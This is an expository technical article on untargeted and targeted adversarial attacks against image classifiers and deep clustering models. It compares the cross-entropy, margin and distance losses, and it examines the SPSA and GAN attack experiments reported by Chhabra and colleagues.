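# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks on classifiers and clusterings

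## Assignments, perturbations and the meanings of "targeted"

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model put that input in the wrong group. The group may be a class, such as "cat" or "spam", which people defined in advance and taught to the model through labelled examples, or a cluster, which an algorithm found in unlabelled data. An untargeted attack succeeds when the input ends up in any group other than its original one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the input ends up in a group the attacker chose beforehand. For example, an untargeted attack is enough to stop a face-recognition system from recognising someone, but making the system take them for a particular colleague requires a targeted attack.

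### From an input to an assignment

A classifier receives an input x as a list of numbers. For a greyscale image these are the pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network turns the list into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, z(x), and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into the output vector, p(x):

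p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The entries of p(x) lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, so researchers treat entry i as the probability that x belongs to class i. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows this convention. The assignment is the position of the largest entry.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (2, 1, 0) for some input. Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), so the assignment is class 1. If an attacker alters the input so that the logits become (1.4, 1.6, 0), the probabilities become about (0.41, 0.49, 0.10) and the assignment changes to class 2, even though its probability is just under one half. This change counts as a success for an untargeted attack or a targeted attack aimed at class 2, but as a failure for a targeted attack aimed at class 3. Softmax preserves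 the order of the logits, so the assignment changes exactly when another logit overtakes the largest one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes share the largest logit, and the target region of a chosen class t is the set of inputs that the model assigns to t.

Deep clustering models, which use neural networks to sort unlabelled data, produce the same kind of output. *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, 2022) describes such a model as a function that takes n samples and returns a table with n rows and k columns. Each row holds one sample's softmax memberships in the k clusters, and the largest membership determines the sample's cluster. To an attacker, a row looks just like a classifier's output vector, but the clustering model never uses the true labels in training.

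Other clustering methods give only a hard assignment. The best known is k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. A hard assignment can still be written as a one-hot vector e_t, which has a 1 in position t and 0 everywhere else. With four clusters, e_3 is (0, 0, 1, 0). For a soft model, e_t means complete certainty that the sample belongs to t. A softmax output can get arbitrarily close to e_t but never reaches it, because the exponential of a finite logit is never zero.

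### How much the attacker may change, and what the attacker can see

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x and must keep its size, ‖δ‖, at or below a perturbation budget ε. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviewed 86 papers, and most of the attacks in them limit the perturbation with a distance measure of this sort.

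Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two norms can rank a pair of perturbations in opposite order. In a 28 by 28 pixel image, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. A budget therefore means little without its norm, and conventions vary even within a norm. Some papers divide the Euclidean norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which makes the reported value 28 times smaller for an image of this size.

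Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither norm captures exactly what a human viewer would notice, and they decline to pick a best one. In other domains, the budget reflects a different concern. A malware author can alter a program only so far before it stops working as intended, and *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) justifies its distance limit on those grounds.

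*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, w·x, where w is a list of n weights, to explain why tiny changes are enough to cause errors. Under a maximum-norm budget ε, the best way to raise the score is to move every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·n, so the effect of a fixed budget grows with n. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and a budget of 0.1 (figures chosen only for illustration), the score rises by almost 4. Random noise changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. This linear account may not explain every adversarial example in deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that it explains a significant share of the errors that different models have in common.

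Finding a good perturbation depends on what the attacker can observe. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which each output changes with each pixel. With score-based access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the output vector, but can make small changes to the input and see whether a rival label's probability rises. With label-only access, which Chhabra and colleagues call decision-based, the attacker sees only the assignment. The assignment stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary, so the attacker can't tell from most single queries which way to change the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides evasion attacks (those that alter the inputs to a trained model) into white-box and black-box attacks, and score-based and label-only access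 both fall under black-box.

Attackers with limited access to a model can sometimes train a substitute, attack that, and submit the result to the real system. This relies on transfer, which is when a perturbation made on one model also works on another. Carlini and Wagner cite this possibility to argue that their assumption of white-box access is realistic. Knowledge of the data is separate from access to the model. Chhabra and colleagues give their attacker the whole dataset but only score-based access to the model, and they list the need for the dataset among the limitations of their attack.

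### Where the two goals came from

Both goals date from the first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks, and they were mixed together from the start. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the classifier assigns the image x + r to a chosen label l, with all pixels still in the valid range. Because they could not solve this exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss on l, which is large when the model gives l a low probability, and searched for a weight at which the classifier assigned the altered image to l. This is a targeted attack, and in their best-known figure the network classifies a set of slightly altered photographs all as "ostrich". Yet their abstract describes the perturbations as the result of maximising the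 network's prediction error, which is an untargeted goal, and when they tested the altered images on other networks, they counted any misclassification as a success.

Goodfellow and colleagues dropped the destination. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss on the true class y and takes one step that raises it:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss and θ the model's parameters. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever makes the true class less likely. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The formula does not specify which wrong digit the classifier should output.

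### What clustering lacks

Both the formula and the usual definition of an untargeted attack on a classifier refer to the true class. Carlini and Wagner define such an attack as a search for a nearby input whose assignment differs from the correct label. A clustering model has no correct label. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, remark that "misclustering" is not well defined, unlike misclassification. Cluster numbers are also arbitrary, so the same group may be cluster 3 in one run of an algorithm and cluster 7 in the next.

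The attacker does have the assignment that the model gave before the attack, which can serve as the reference point for both classifiers and clusterings. The choice of reference matters even for classifiers. If it is the true label, an input that the model already misclassifies counts as a successful untargeted attack with no perturbation, whereas if it is the original assignment, every successful attack requires a perturbation.

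In their work on deep clustering, Chhabra and colleagues take the original cluster memberships as the reference. They reason that because the model was accurate before the attack, a sample that leaves its original cluster must now be in the wrong one according to the true labels. This assumes that each cluster represents a different class. In their examples, they name each cluster after the majority class among its members, so two clusters can get the same name. A photograph that moves from one "dog" cluster to another has changed its assignment without becoming an error. This is probably rare with accurate models, but it means that what the attack optimises can differ from what the evaluation counts.

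For evaluation, researchers use true labels that the model never had. A common score is normalized mutual information (NMI), which measures how much knowing a sample's cluster reduces uncertainty about its true class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An NMI of 0 means the clusters carry no information about the classes, while 1 means the clusters and classes are the same groups, even if they are numbered differently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Chhabra and colleagues report that their attack cut the NMI of a model called MiCE from 0.73 to 0.20.

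Because NMI ignores how the clusters are numbered, it is a poor guide to whether individual attacks succeeded. Suppose an attacker moved every sample in cluster 1 to cluster 2, every sample in cluster 2 to cluster 3, and so on, with the last cluster's samples moving to cluster 1. Every attack would have succeeded, targeted or untargeted, but the NMI would not have changed. A fall in NMI shows that the attack has mixed samples from different classes, but not what share of samples moved or whether they went where the attacker wanted.

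### Frozen models and recomputed clusterings

An ordinary classifier is frozen once training ends, as is a deep clustering model in normal use, meaning that attacked inputs do not change the model. Its decision boundaries and its class or cluster labels stay fixed, and the assignment of one sample normally does not affect the assignment of another. To change a sample's assignment, the attacker has to move that sample across a fixed boundary.

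Traditional clustering mostly has no separate test phase in which a finished model receives new inputs. Biggio and colleagues, who point this out, write a clustering algorithm as a function of an entire dataset, so the attacked samples are part of the data from which the algorithm builds the clusters. When the clustering is recomputed, the attack can therefore move the boundaries, and perturbing one sample can change the assignments of unperturbed samples. The cluster numbers may change as well, so "the same cluster as before" needs its own definition.

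Which of the two cases applies depends more on how people use a method than on the method itself. For example, k-means becomes a frozen model if one runs it once, keeps the centres, and assigns all later points to the nearest one. Real services can also fall between the two cases. Chhabra and colleagues attacked Face++ without knowing which algorithm it used. This commercial service groups the photographs in an album by person and returns only group numbers. Its neural network may well be frozen, but the service groups an album's photographs jointly, so the attacked images could have influenced one another's groups.

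### Other things called a "target"

In the literature on classifiers, the target of a "targeted attack" is the class or cluster t in which the attacker wants the sample to end up. Szegedy and colleagues use "target label" in this sense. In papers on clustering, "target" often means something else.

Biggio and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it affects only the clustering of a given subset of samples, and "indiscriminate" if it may affect any sample. This distinction is separate from whether the attacker wants a sample assigned to a particular class or cluster. If an attacker alters one photograph sent to a frozen model and does not care which class it ends up in, the attack is untargeted because it has no chosen destination, but it is targeted in Biggio and colleagues' sense because it affects only that photograph. An attack can also be targeted in both senses, as when an attacker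 hides particular malware samples inside a particular existing cluster. Confusingly, Biggio and colleagues call the whole arrangement that such an attacker hopes for the "target clustering".

The "target sample" in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* is the one data point that the attacker perturbs. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra note that this point need not be misclustered itself, since the aim is to push other points across the boundary when the algorithm runs again. They call the cluster that receives those other points the "target cluster", where "target" again means destination. They write the perturbed point as x_t, and this t is unrelated to the t in e_t.

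Papers on black-box attacks also use "target model" for the model under attack, as opposed to the substitute on which the attacker practises, so even an untargeted attack has a target model. Goodfellow and colleagues follow ordinary machine-learning usage in calling the labels that a model learns to predict "targets". In their formula, the target y is the true class, which the attacker wants the model not to predict.

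## The untargeted objective: moving a sample away from its assignment

Let c be the assignment that a frozen model gives to x before the attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for which

argmax_j p_j(x + δ) ≠ c

where argmax_j means the position of the largest entry. This condition is either true or false, and a slight change to δ nearly always leaves it as it was. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to move in. In practice, attackers maximise a loss instead, a number that changes gradually with the input and usually grows as the sample nears a decision boundary. The choice of loss matters, because a higher loss does not always mean that the sample is closer to a new assignment, and some losses favour a particular destination that the attacker never chose.

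### Cross-entropy and the margin

The most common loss is the cross-entropy on the original label, −log p_c(x + δ), which grows as the original assignment becomes less probable. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step up this loss, with the true class in place of c. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) defines the untargeted attack as several such steps, using projected gradient descent (PGD). In its usual form, PGD starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips any pixel that has moved by more than ε. Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier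 that was 92% accurate on clean images, allowing each pixel to change by 8/255. One step reduced its accuracy to 16%, and seven steps reduced it to 0%.

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is p_j for a rival class j and p_c − 1 for the original class c. If the output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is the original, the derivatives are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the loss rises fastest when the first logit falls and the other two rise, the second twice as much as the third. Cross-entropy therefore gives more weight to rivals that are already likely. When the model is almost certain of c, all the derivatives are close to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so small values don't affect it unless they round to exactly zero.

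Cross-entropy depends only on p_c, which does not always determine the assignment. Class c must have the highest probability when p_c is above one half, and cannot have it when p_c is below 1/k, where k is the number of classes. Between those values, the assignment depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

The margin avoids this ambiguity. It is the best rival logit minus the original one:

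max_{j≠c} z_j(x + δ) − z_c(x + δ)

The margin, which is the logit of the leading rival j minus that of the original class c, is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, minimise the same quantity with its sign reversed. They consider it easier to optimise than cross-entropy because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input. The margin's derivative is 1 with respect to the rival's logit and −1 with respect to the original one, however confident the model is. An attacker who sees only the output probabilities can still compute the margin as log p_j − log p_c, since the softmax denominator cancels.

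Sriramanan and colleagues attacked ten defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, once with cross-entropy and once with a rescaled margin, using the same budget and number of steps. The margin reduced accuracy more on seven classifiers, and cross-entropy did on the other three. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, in the margin's favour. The margin is therefore usually the better choice, though not by much. It is less clear whether to compute it from logits. The argument about linearity supports doing so, but in a separate test on one classifier, Sriramanan and colleagues got stronger attacks from the difference between probabilities.

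With either loss, an attack can fail even though a successful perturbation exists, because the first gradient may point towards the wrong class. Sriramanan and colleagues describe a case in which that class's boundary lies outside the budget, while another class is within reach in a different direction.

### Distance from the original output vector

Chhabra and colleagues use a loss that needs no label at all. For sample X_i, let M_i be the output vector before the attack and C(X_i + δ) the output vector after it. The attacker solves

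max_δ ‖M_i − C(X_i + δ)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the norm in the objective is Euclidean. They describe this as an untargeted attack and note that putting a one-hot vector in place of M_i would give a targeted one. The loss suits clustering because it requires only the model's earlier output.

To see what this objective favours, write M for M_i and q for the output vector after the attack. Squaring the distance does not change which q is best, and it simplifies the algebra. All possible output vectors form the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. With three clusters, this is a triangle whose corners are e_1, e_2 and e_3. The squared distance from M is a convex function, meaning that along any straight line its largest value lies at one of the ends, so its maximum over the simplex lies at a corner. At corner e_j it equals

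‖M − e_j‖² = ‖M‖² − 2M_j + 1

Only the middle term depends on j, and the sum is largest when M_j is smallest. The loss therefore reaches its maximum when the model assigns the sample with complete certainty to the cluster it originally gave the lowest probability, even though the attacker chose no target cluster.

With M = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the squared distances to the three corners are 0.14, 1.14 and 1.34, so moving the sample entirely into cluster 3 scores about 18% more than moving it entirely into cluster 2. With M = (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), the two rival corners score 1.931 and 1.951, a difference of about 1%. In general, the scores of two rivals differ by twice the difference between their original memberships. When the model is nearly certain of c, both memberships are close to zero and so is their difference, which means the hidden target is strong only for samples about which the model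 was unsure.

The budget weakens this effect further, because an attacker can choose only x + δ, not q directly, and the corners may be far out of reach. Suppose that the best attainable outputs for the first sample are (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) toward cluster 2 and (0.35, 0.10, 0.55) toward cluster 3. Their squared distances from M are 0.915 and 0.335, so the maximum now lies in cluster 2, the likelier of the two rivals.

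### When a larger distance is no closer to success

The table below compares the three losses for a sample that starts at M = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The logarithms are natural.

| Output vector | Assignment changed? | Cross-entropy | Margin | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the original | no | 0.36 | −1.25 | 0 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | no | 0.02 | −4.58 | 0.123 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | no | 0.92 | −0.29 | 0.140 |
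| (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) | yes | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.135 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | yes | 3.00 | 2.89 | 0.915 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | yes | 3.00 | 2.89 | 1.085 |

The output (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is a failure because cluster 1 still has the largest membership, but both cross-entropy and distance rank it above the successful output (0.44, 0.46, 0.10). Only the margin ranks them correctly. The last two rows show the hidden target, because their cross-entropy and margin are the same but the distance is greater for cluster 3.

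Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may keep its assignment after the attack. They attribute this to output vectors that have not moved far enough apart, and report that it seldom happens in their experiments. For the sample in the table, a squared distance above 0.24 guarantees a new assignment, and one below 0.125 rules it out. Between these values, the assignment may or may not change. This uncertain range is wider when there are more clusters. For example, if a model with ten clusters initially places almost all of a sample's membership in cluster 1, splitting the membership evenly between clusters 1 and 2 gives a squared distance of about 0.5, and any further shift towards cluster 2 makes the attack succeed. Spreading the membership almost evenly over all ten clusters gives about 0.9, yet the attack fails if cluster 1 keeps a tiny lead.

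### Why the distance loss needs a random start

The distance loss also provides no usable gradient at the unperturbed sample. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared distance with respect to δ is 2Jᵀ(q − M), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output vector with respect to the input. At δ = 0, q equals M, so the loss is at its minimum, the gradient is zero, and a gradient attack that starts there never moves. The unsquared distance is not differentiable at that point. Cross-entropy and the margin avoid this problem because their gradients at the unperturbed sample are generally nonzero.

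The same difficulty arises in TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). During training, TRADES searches for perturbed images whose output vectors differ as much as possible from those of the clean images, though it measures the difference with cross-entropy between the two vectors. This measure has a minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and starts gradient ascent from the noisy image.

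A random start gets the attack moving, but it may move the wrong way. For any sample that is not already certain, every corner of the simplex is a local maximum of the distance, including the corner of the original cluster. If the initial noise raises the membership of cluster 1, gradient ascent can keep raising it and end near (1, 0, 0), where the squared distance is 0.14 and the model is more certain of the original assignment than before. The second row of the table is a point on this path. Several random starts would reduce this risk but require more computation.

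The early steps also need not move the sample toward the least likely cluster. Suppose the noise changes M = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.68, 0.215, 0.105). The derivative of the squared distance is then about 3.4 times as large for the second logit as for the third, so the attack moves the sample mostly toward cluster 2. Sriramanan and colleagues explain that the gradient weights each class by the change in its probability so far, an effect they compare to momentum. Which cluster gains first depends on the noise and on how sensitive each output is to the input, and the loss then reinforces that early gain.

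Sriramanan and colleagues' Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises the margin between probabilities plus λ times the squared distance between the clean and attacked output vectors. It begins by adding or subtracting ε at random in every pixel, which avoids the distance term's zero gradient at the clean input. The weight λ then falls steadily to zero, so the distance term smooths the loss early on and the last steps optimise the margin alone. On the ten defended classifiers, a single run of GAMA left accuracy between 0.9 and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two AutoPGD runs. Some of that gain may come from the different starting noise and step sizes, but the decaying distance term helped in tests that varied the parts of GAMA separately.

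### Does the distance loss beat the margin on clusterings?

In the appendix to their paper on deep clustering, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) make the stronger claim that the distance loss works better than the margin loss against clustering models. They compare it with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an adversarial attack. SPSA needs only the model's scores. It adds a small random pattern of plus and minus steps to the image, separately subtracts it from the original, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two losses. It averages many estimates before each update. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA with the margin loss to show that several published defences were much weaker than they had seemed. The attack reduced the accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%.

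Chhabra and colleagues first object that the margin in that attack uses the true label, which an attacker on a clustering does not have. They easily fix this by substituting the model's own prediction. Their main argument is that the margin attack only has to move a sample out of its cluster, whereas the distance loss is meant to put it in the least likely one, which they call "clearly a more powerful attack". They add that deep clustering models tend to be over-confident or under-confident about certain clusters. Over-confidence would count against their argument, though, because the hidden target nearly disappears when the model is close to certain.

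Chhabra and colleagues give an example with four samples whose true classes and original clusters are both [1, 2, 3, 4]. An attack that changes the clusters to [4, 3, 2, 1] moves every sample, so it succeeds completely by the margin's standard, but NMI is still 1 because the attack has only renumbered the clusters. If the clusters become [1, 1, 1, 1], NMI is 0. They expect their loss to produce a result closer to the second.

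If the model is nearly certain before and after the attack, the distance loss scores the harmless relabelling [4, 3, 2, 1] higher than [1, 1, 1, 1], so the example does not show that this loss does better than the margin. A sample that changes cluster contributes a squared distance of about 2, and a sample that stays contributes about 0. The relabelling therefore scores about 8, while [1, 1, 1, 1] scores about 6 because the first sample has not moved. Like the margin, the loss adds up a separate term for each sample, and no term depends on whether different samples end up together.

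Samples could still end up together if the model gave the same cluster the lowest probability for most of them, though that cluster's own members would have to move elsewhere. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, each with its own cluster, and the attack moves all samples from nine clusters into the tenth, and the tenth's original members into one of the nine. NMI would then be about 0.25. The hidden target could therefore plausibly produce a low NMI, but only if most samples share the same least likely cluster, and the example does not address whether they do.

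### The SPSA experiment

Chhabra and colleagues also compared SPSA directly with their own attack. They attacked SPICE, the most accurate clustering model in their study, and RUC, which its designers had trained to resist perturbations. They ran SPSA twice, once with the true labels and once with the model's predicted labels. Their own attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator learns to turn each image into a perturbation that makes the distance loss large. The discriminator learns to tell attacked images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. NMI before and after each attack was as follows.

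| Dataset and model | Before | SPSA, true labels | SPSA, predicted labels | GAN with distance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SPICE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, RUC | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, SPICE | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, RUC | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| STL-10, SPICE | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| STL-10, RUC | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

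With the true labels, SPSA had no effect on SPICE on CIFAR-10, probably because the cluster numbers did not match the class numbers. If the model puts images of class 7 in cluster 3, their membership in cluster 7 is already low, so the margin is positive before the attack starts. With predicted labels, SPSA cut NMI from 0.85 to 0.64, so an attack with the margin loss can work on a clustering model. The GAN attack did much more damage in all six cases. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that the difference in losses may explain this, but the two attacks also differed in several other ways.

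The two attacks had different perturbation budgets. The GAN attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm, to 12.04 for SPICE on CIFAR-10, while SPSA limited its maximum norm to the value used in a public CIFAR-10 challenge, presumably the customary 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean norm of 1.74, about one seventh of the GAN attack's budget.

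The parameter tables for the GAN attack do not give the pixel scale, so this ratio is uncertain. They list a "clamping" value of 0.22, which seems to be the largest change allowed to any one value. Multiplying it by the square root of 3,072 gives 12.19, just above the stated budget of 12.04. For another model, MiCE, the clamping value of 0.1 gives 5.54, exactly the budget in the table. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.22 is 56/255, seven times what SPSA was presumably allowed. But many image models first divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the 0.22 applies after that step, it equals 11/255 to 14/255 on the original scale, or about 1.4 to 1.8 times the SPSA limit. The GAN attack had the larger budget under either convention, and under the first, the difference in budget alone could explain most of the gap.

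Chhabra and colleagues also gave SPSA few queries. They limited both attacks to 400, counting one query for each batch of images. With 10,000 test images and batches of 256, the size they used when counting queries for their main experiments, this allows about five SPSA steps per image, each based on a single random pattern. By contrast, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA on a classifier for 40 steps with a batch size of 8,192, or more than 300,000 evaluations per image. With that many evaluations, SPSA reached margin values similar to those of PGD and left the classifier 64.9% accurate, against 61.1% for PGD. With only five rough estimates of the slope per image, Chhabra and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of SPSA, and therefore of the margin loss.

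The GAN attack could make better use of the same number of queries, because its generator learns from all the images at once, while SPSA starts afresh with each one. A single generator may also easily learn one pattern that pushes many different images into the same cluster, which would lower NMI whatever the loss. Chhabra and colleagues argue that the optimiser is largely irrelevant, citing a similar remark by Uesato and colleagues, but in the same paragraph they say they expect GANs to work better because GANs are powerful models. Uesato and colleagues were comparing SPSA with two other methods that search separately for each image, so their remark does not obviously extend to a trained generator. Running SPSA with the distance loss, or training the generator with the margin, using the same, sufficiently large number of queries, would show how much of the gap is due to the loss.

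## The targeted objective: steering a sample with a one-hot vector

Chhabra and colleagues cover targeted attacks in a footnote. They suggest that an attacker can send a sample to a particular cluster by taking the untargeted distance loss, ‖M_i − C(X_i + δ)‖, and replacing the original output vector M_i with the one-hot vector e_t. They don't mention there that the direction of the optimisation must also change. An untargeted attacker maximises the distance to move the output away from its starting point, M_i, whereas a targeted attacker must minimise it to bring the output close to e_t.

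### What happens if only the vector changes

Write p for the output vector after the attack. Its squared distance from e_t is

‖e_t − p‖² = 1 − 2p_t + ‖p‖²

The squared distance between the model's output and the one-hot target e_t is 0 at e_t and reaches its maximum of 2 at every other corner of the simplex, including the corner of the sample's original cluster. Suppose the model's output for a clean sample is (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) and the attacker wants cluster 3. The squared distance is already 1.951, or 97.5% of the maximum. Maximising it can only make the model more certain of cluster 1 or move the sample to cluster 2, and neither helps the attacker.

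The literal version does accomplish something when a sample starts in cluster t. Its output vector is then close to e_t, so maximising the distance pushes it out of t, which is an untargeted attack. For all other samples, the attacker needs

min_δ ‖e_t − C(X_i + δ)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Chhabra and colleagues may well have taken the reversal for granted, but it also has to appear in the loss that trains their generator. They write the combined objective as

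max_D min_G { L_GAN − α_a · E‖M_i − C(X_i + G(X_i))‖ − α_c · E min(ε − ‖G(X_i)‖, 0) }

Here G is the generator, D the discriminator, E an average over images, L_GAN the discriminator's part of the loss, and the α's are weights. The generator minimises the whole expression, so the minus sign in front of the attack term makes it seek a large distance. In a targeted attack, that sign becomes a plus:

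max_D min_G { L_GAN + α_a · E‖e_t − C(X_i + G(X_i))‖ − α_c · E min(ε − ‖G(X_i)‖, 0) }

The last term keeps its minus sign because the budget works the same way in both attacks. The term is zero when the perturbation is within the budget and adds a penalty when the perturbation exceeds it.

If the attacker forgets to change the sign of the distance term, the generator can score well with a tiny perturbation. Such a perturbation stays within the budget, fools the discriminator and, for any sample that the model confidently puts in another cluster, leaves the distance from e_t near its maximum. Training would then appear to go well even though no new samples reached the target cluster.

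The attack on which Chhabra and colleagues modelled theirs does include the reversal. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) train the generator to minimise the distance between the prediction and the target class or, in an untargeted attack, the negative of the distance from the true class. Their targeted attack on MNIST, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3, succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator's part of the loss. A frozen clustering model returns the same kind of output vector as a classifier, so I expect a targeted generator to work on it too.

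### A softer target than e_t

The idea of training a network to minimise the distance to a one-hot vector predates the attack on clusterings. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, mention the one-hot vector as the simplest target for a network that turns images into adversarial examples. They also point out that the method requires no labels, only the attacked model's outputs, which makes it suitable for clustering.

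In their own experiments, Baluja and Fischer use a softer target than the one-hot vector. They take the clean output vector, set entry t to α times the largest entry, and rescale the result to sum to one. With α = 1.5, the value they used on MNIST, the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and target class 3 give (0.36, 0.10, 0.54). Class 3 now has the largest entry, but classes 1 and 2 keep their ratio. The squared distance from the clean output is 0.32, compared with 1.34 for e_3. They chose this target because they expected that preserving the rest of the output would require less distortion of the image.

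They trained a separate network for each target digit and did not count images that the classifier already assigned to that digit. The success rate depended heavily on how strongly they penalised changes to the image. For one network design, it rose from 69.1% to 95.9% when they reduced the penalty's weight from 0.010 to 0.001. They did not report the same experiment with e_t, so it is unclear how much the softer target helped.

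### Two cross-entropy directions

The attacker can also use a loss that isn't a distance. In a targeted attack, t replaces the true label, so the lack of labels in clustering is no longer an obstacle. Any targeted loss designed for classifiers also works on a frozen clustering model, provided the attacker can compute it from the available outputs.

The most familiar loss is the cross-entropy on the target, −log p_t, which the attacker minimises. As with the distance loss, the attacker makes two changes to turn the fast gradient sign method into a targeted attack, replacing the true class with t and subtracting the signed gradient instead of adding it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), introduced a targeted method that subtracts the gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the minus sign but wrongly describes the method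 as maximising the cross-entropy.

To compare the two attacks, write the cross-entropy on any label j in terms of the logits:

−log p_j = −z_j + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The first term contributes −1 to the derivative with respect to z_j and nothing to the others. The second contributes p_i to the derivative with respect to each z_i. The gradient is therefore p − e_j. An untargeted attacker climbs the loss on the original class c, and a targeted attacker descends the loss on t, so the two push the logits along

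untargeted: p − e_c

targeted: e_t − p

With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and original class 1, the untargeted direction is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), as before. With target class 3, the targeted direction is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). Both attacks lower the first logit and raise the third. The untargeted attack also raises the second, because any class other than 1 will do and class 2 is the most likely of these, while the targeted attack lowers it because class 2 competes with class 3.

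Splitting each direction into contests between pairs of classes makes the difference clearer:

(−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) = 0.2 · (e_2 − e_1) + 0.1 · (e_3 − e_1)

(−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) = 0.7 · (e_3 − e_1) + 0.2 · (e_3 − e_2)

The untargeted attack pushes the sample away from the original class and toward every other class, weighting each of the others by its probability. The targeted attack pushes the sample toward class 3 and away from every other class, with the same weighting. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) write the targeted gradient this way, but with the classifier's weights for each class in place of the one-hot vectors.

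The angle between the two directions depends on the target. It is about 53 degrees for class 3 and about 26 degrees for class 2, the runner-up. As long as the original class has the highest probability, the angle stays below 90 degrees for every target t, so a small untargeted step in the logits also raises p_t. These angles assume that the attacker can set the logits directly. In reality the attacker changes pixels, and the network determines which combinations of logits are attainable. For instance, if the features that raise the logit for class 3 also raise the logit for class 2, it may be hard to lower one while raising the other.

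### With two classes, only the length differs

With just two classes, such as spam and not spam, leaving the original class means entering the other one. The two goals are the same, and so are the two cross-entropy directions. Listing the original class first, and using p_c + p_t = 1, they are

untargeted: (p_c − 1, p_t) = p_t · (−1, 1)

targeted: (−p_c, 1 − p_t) = p_c · (−1, 1)

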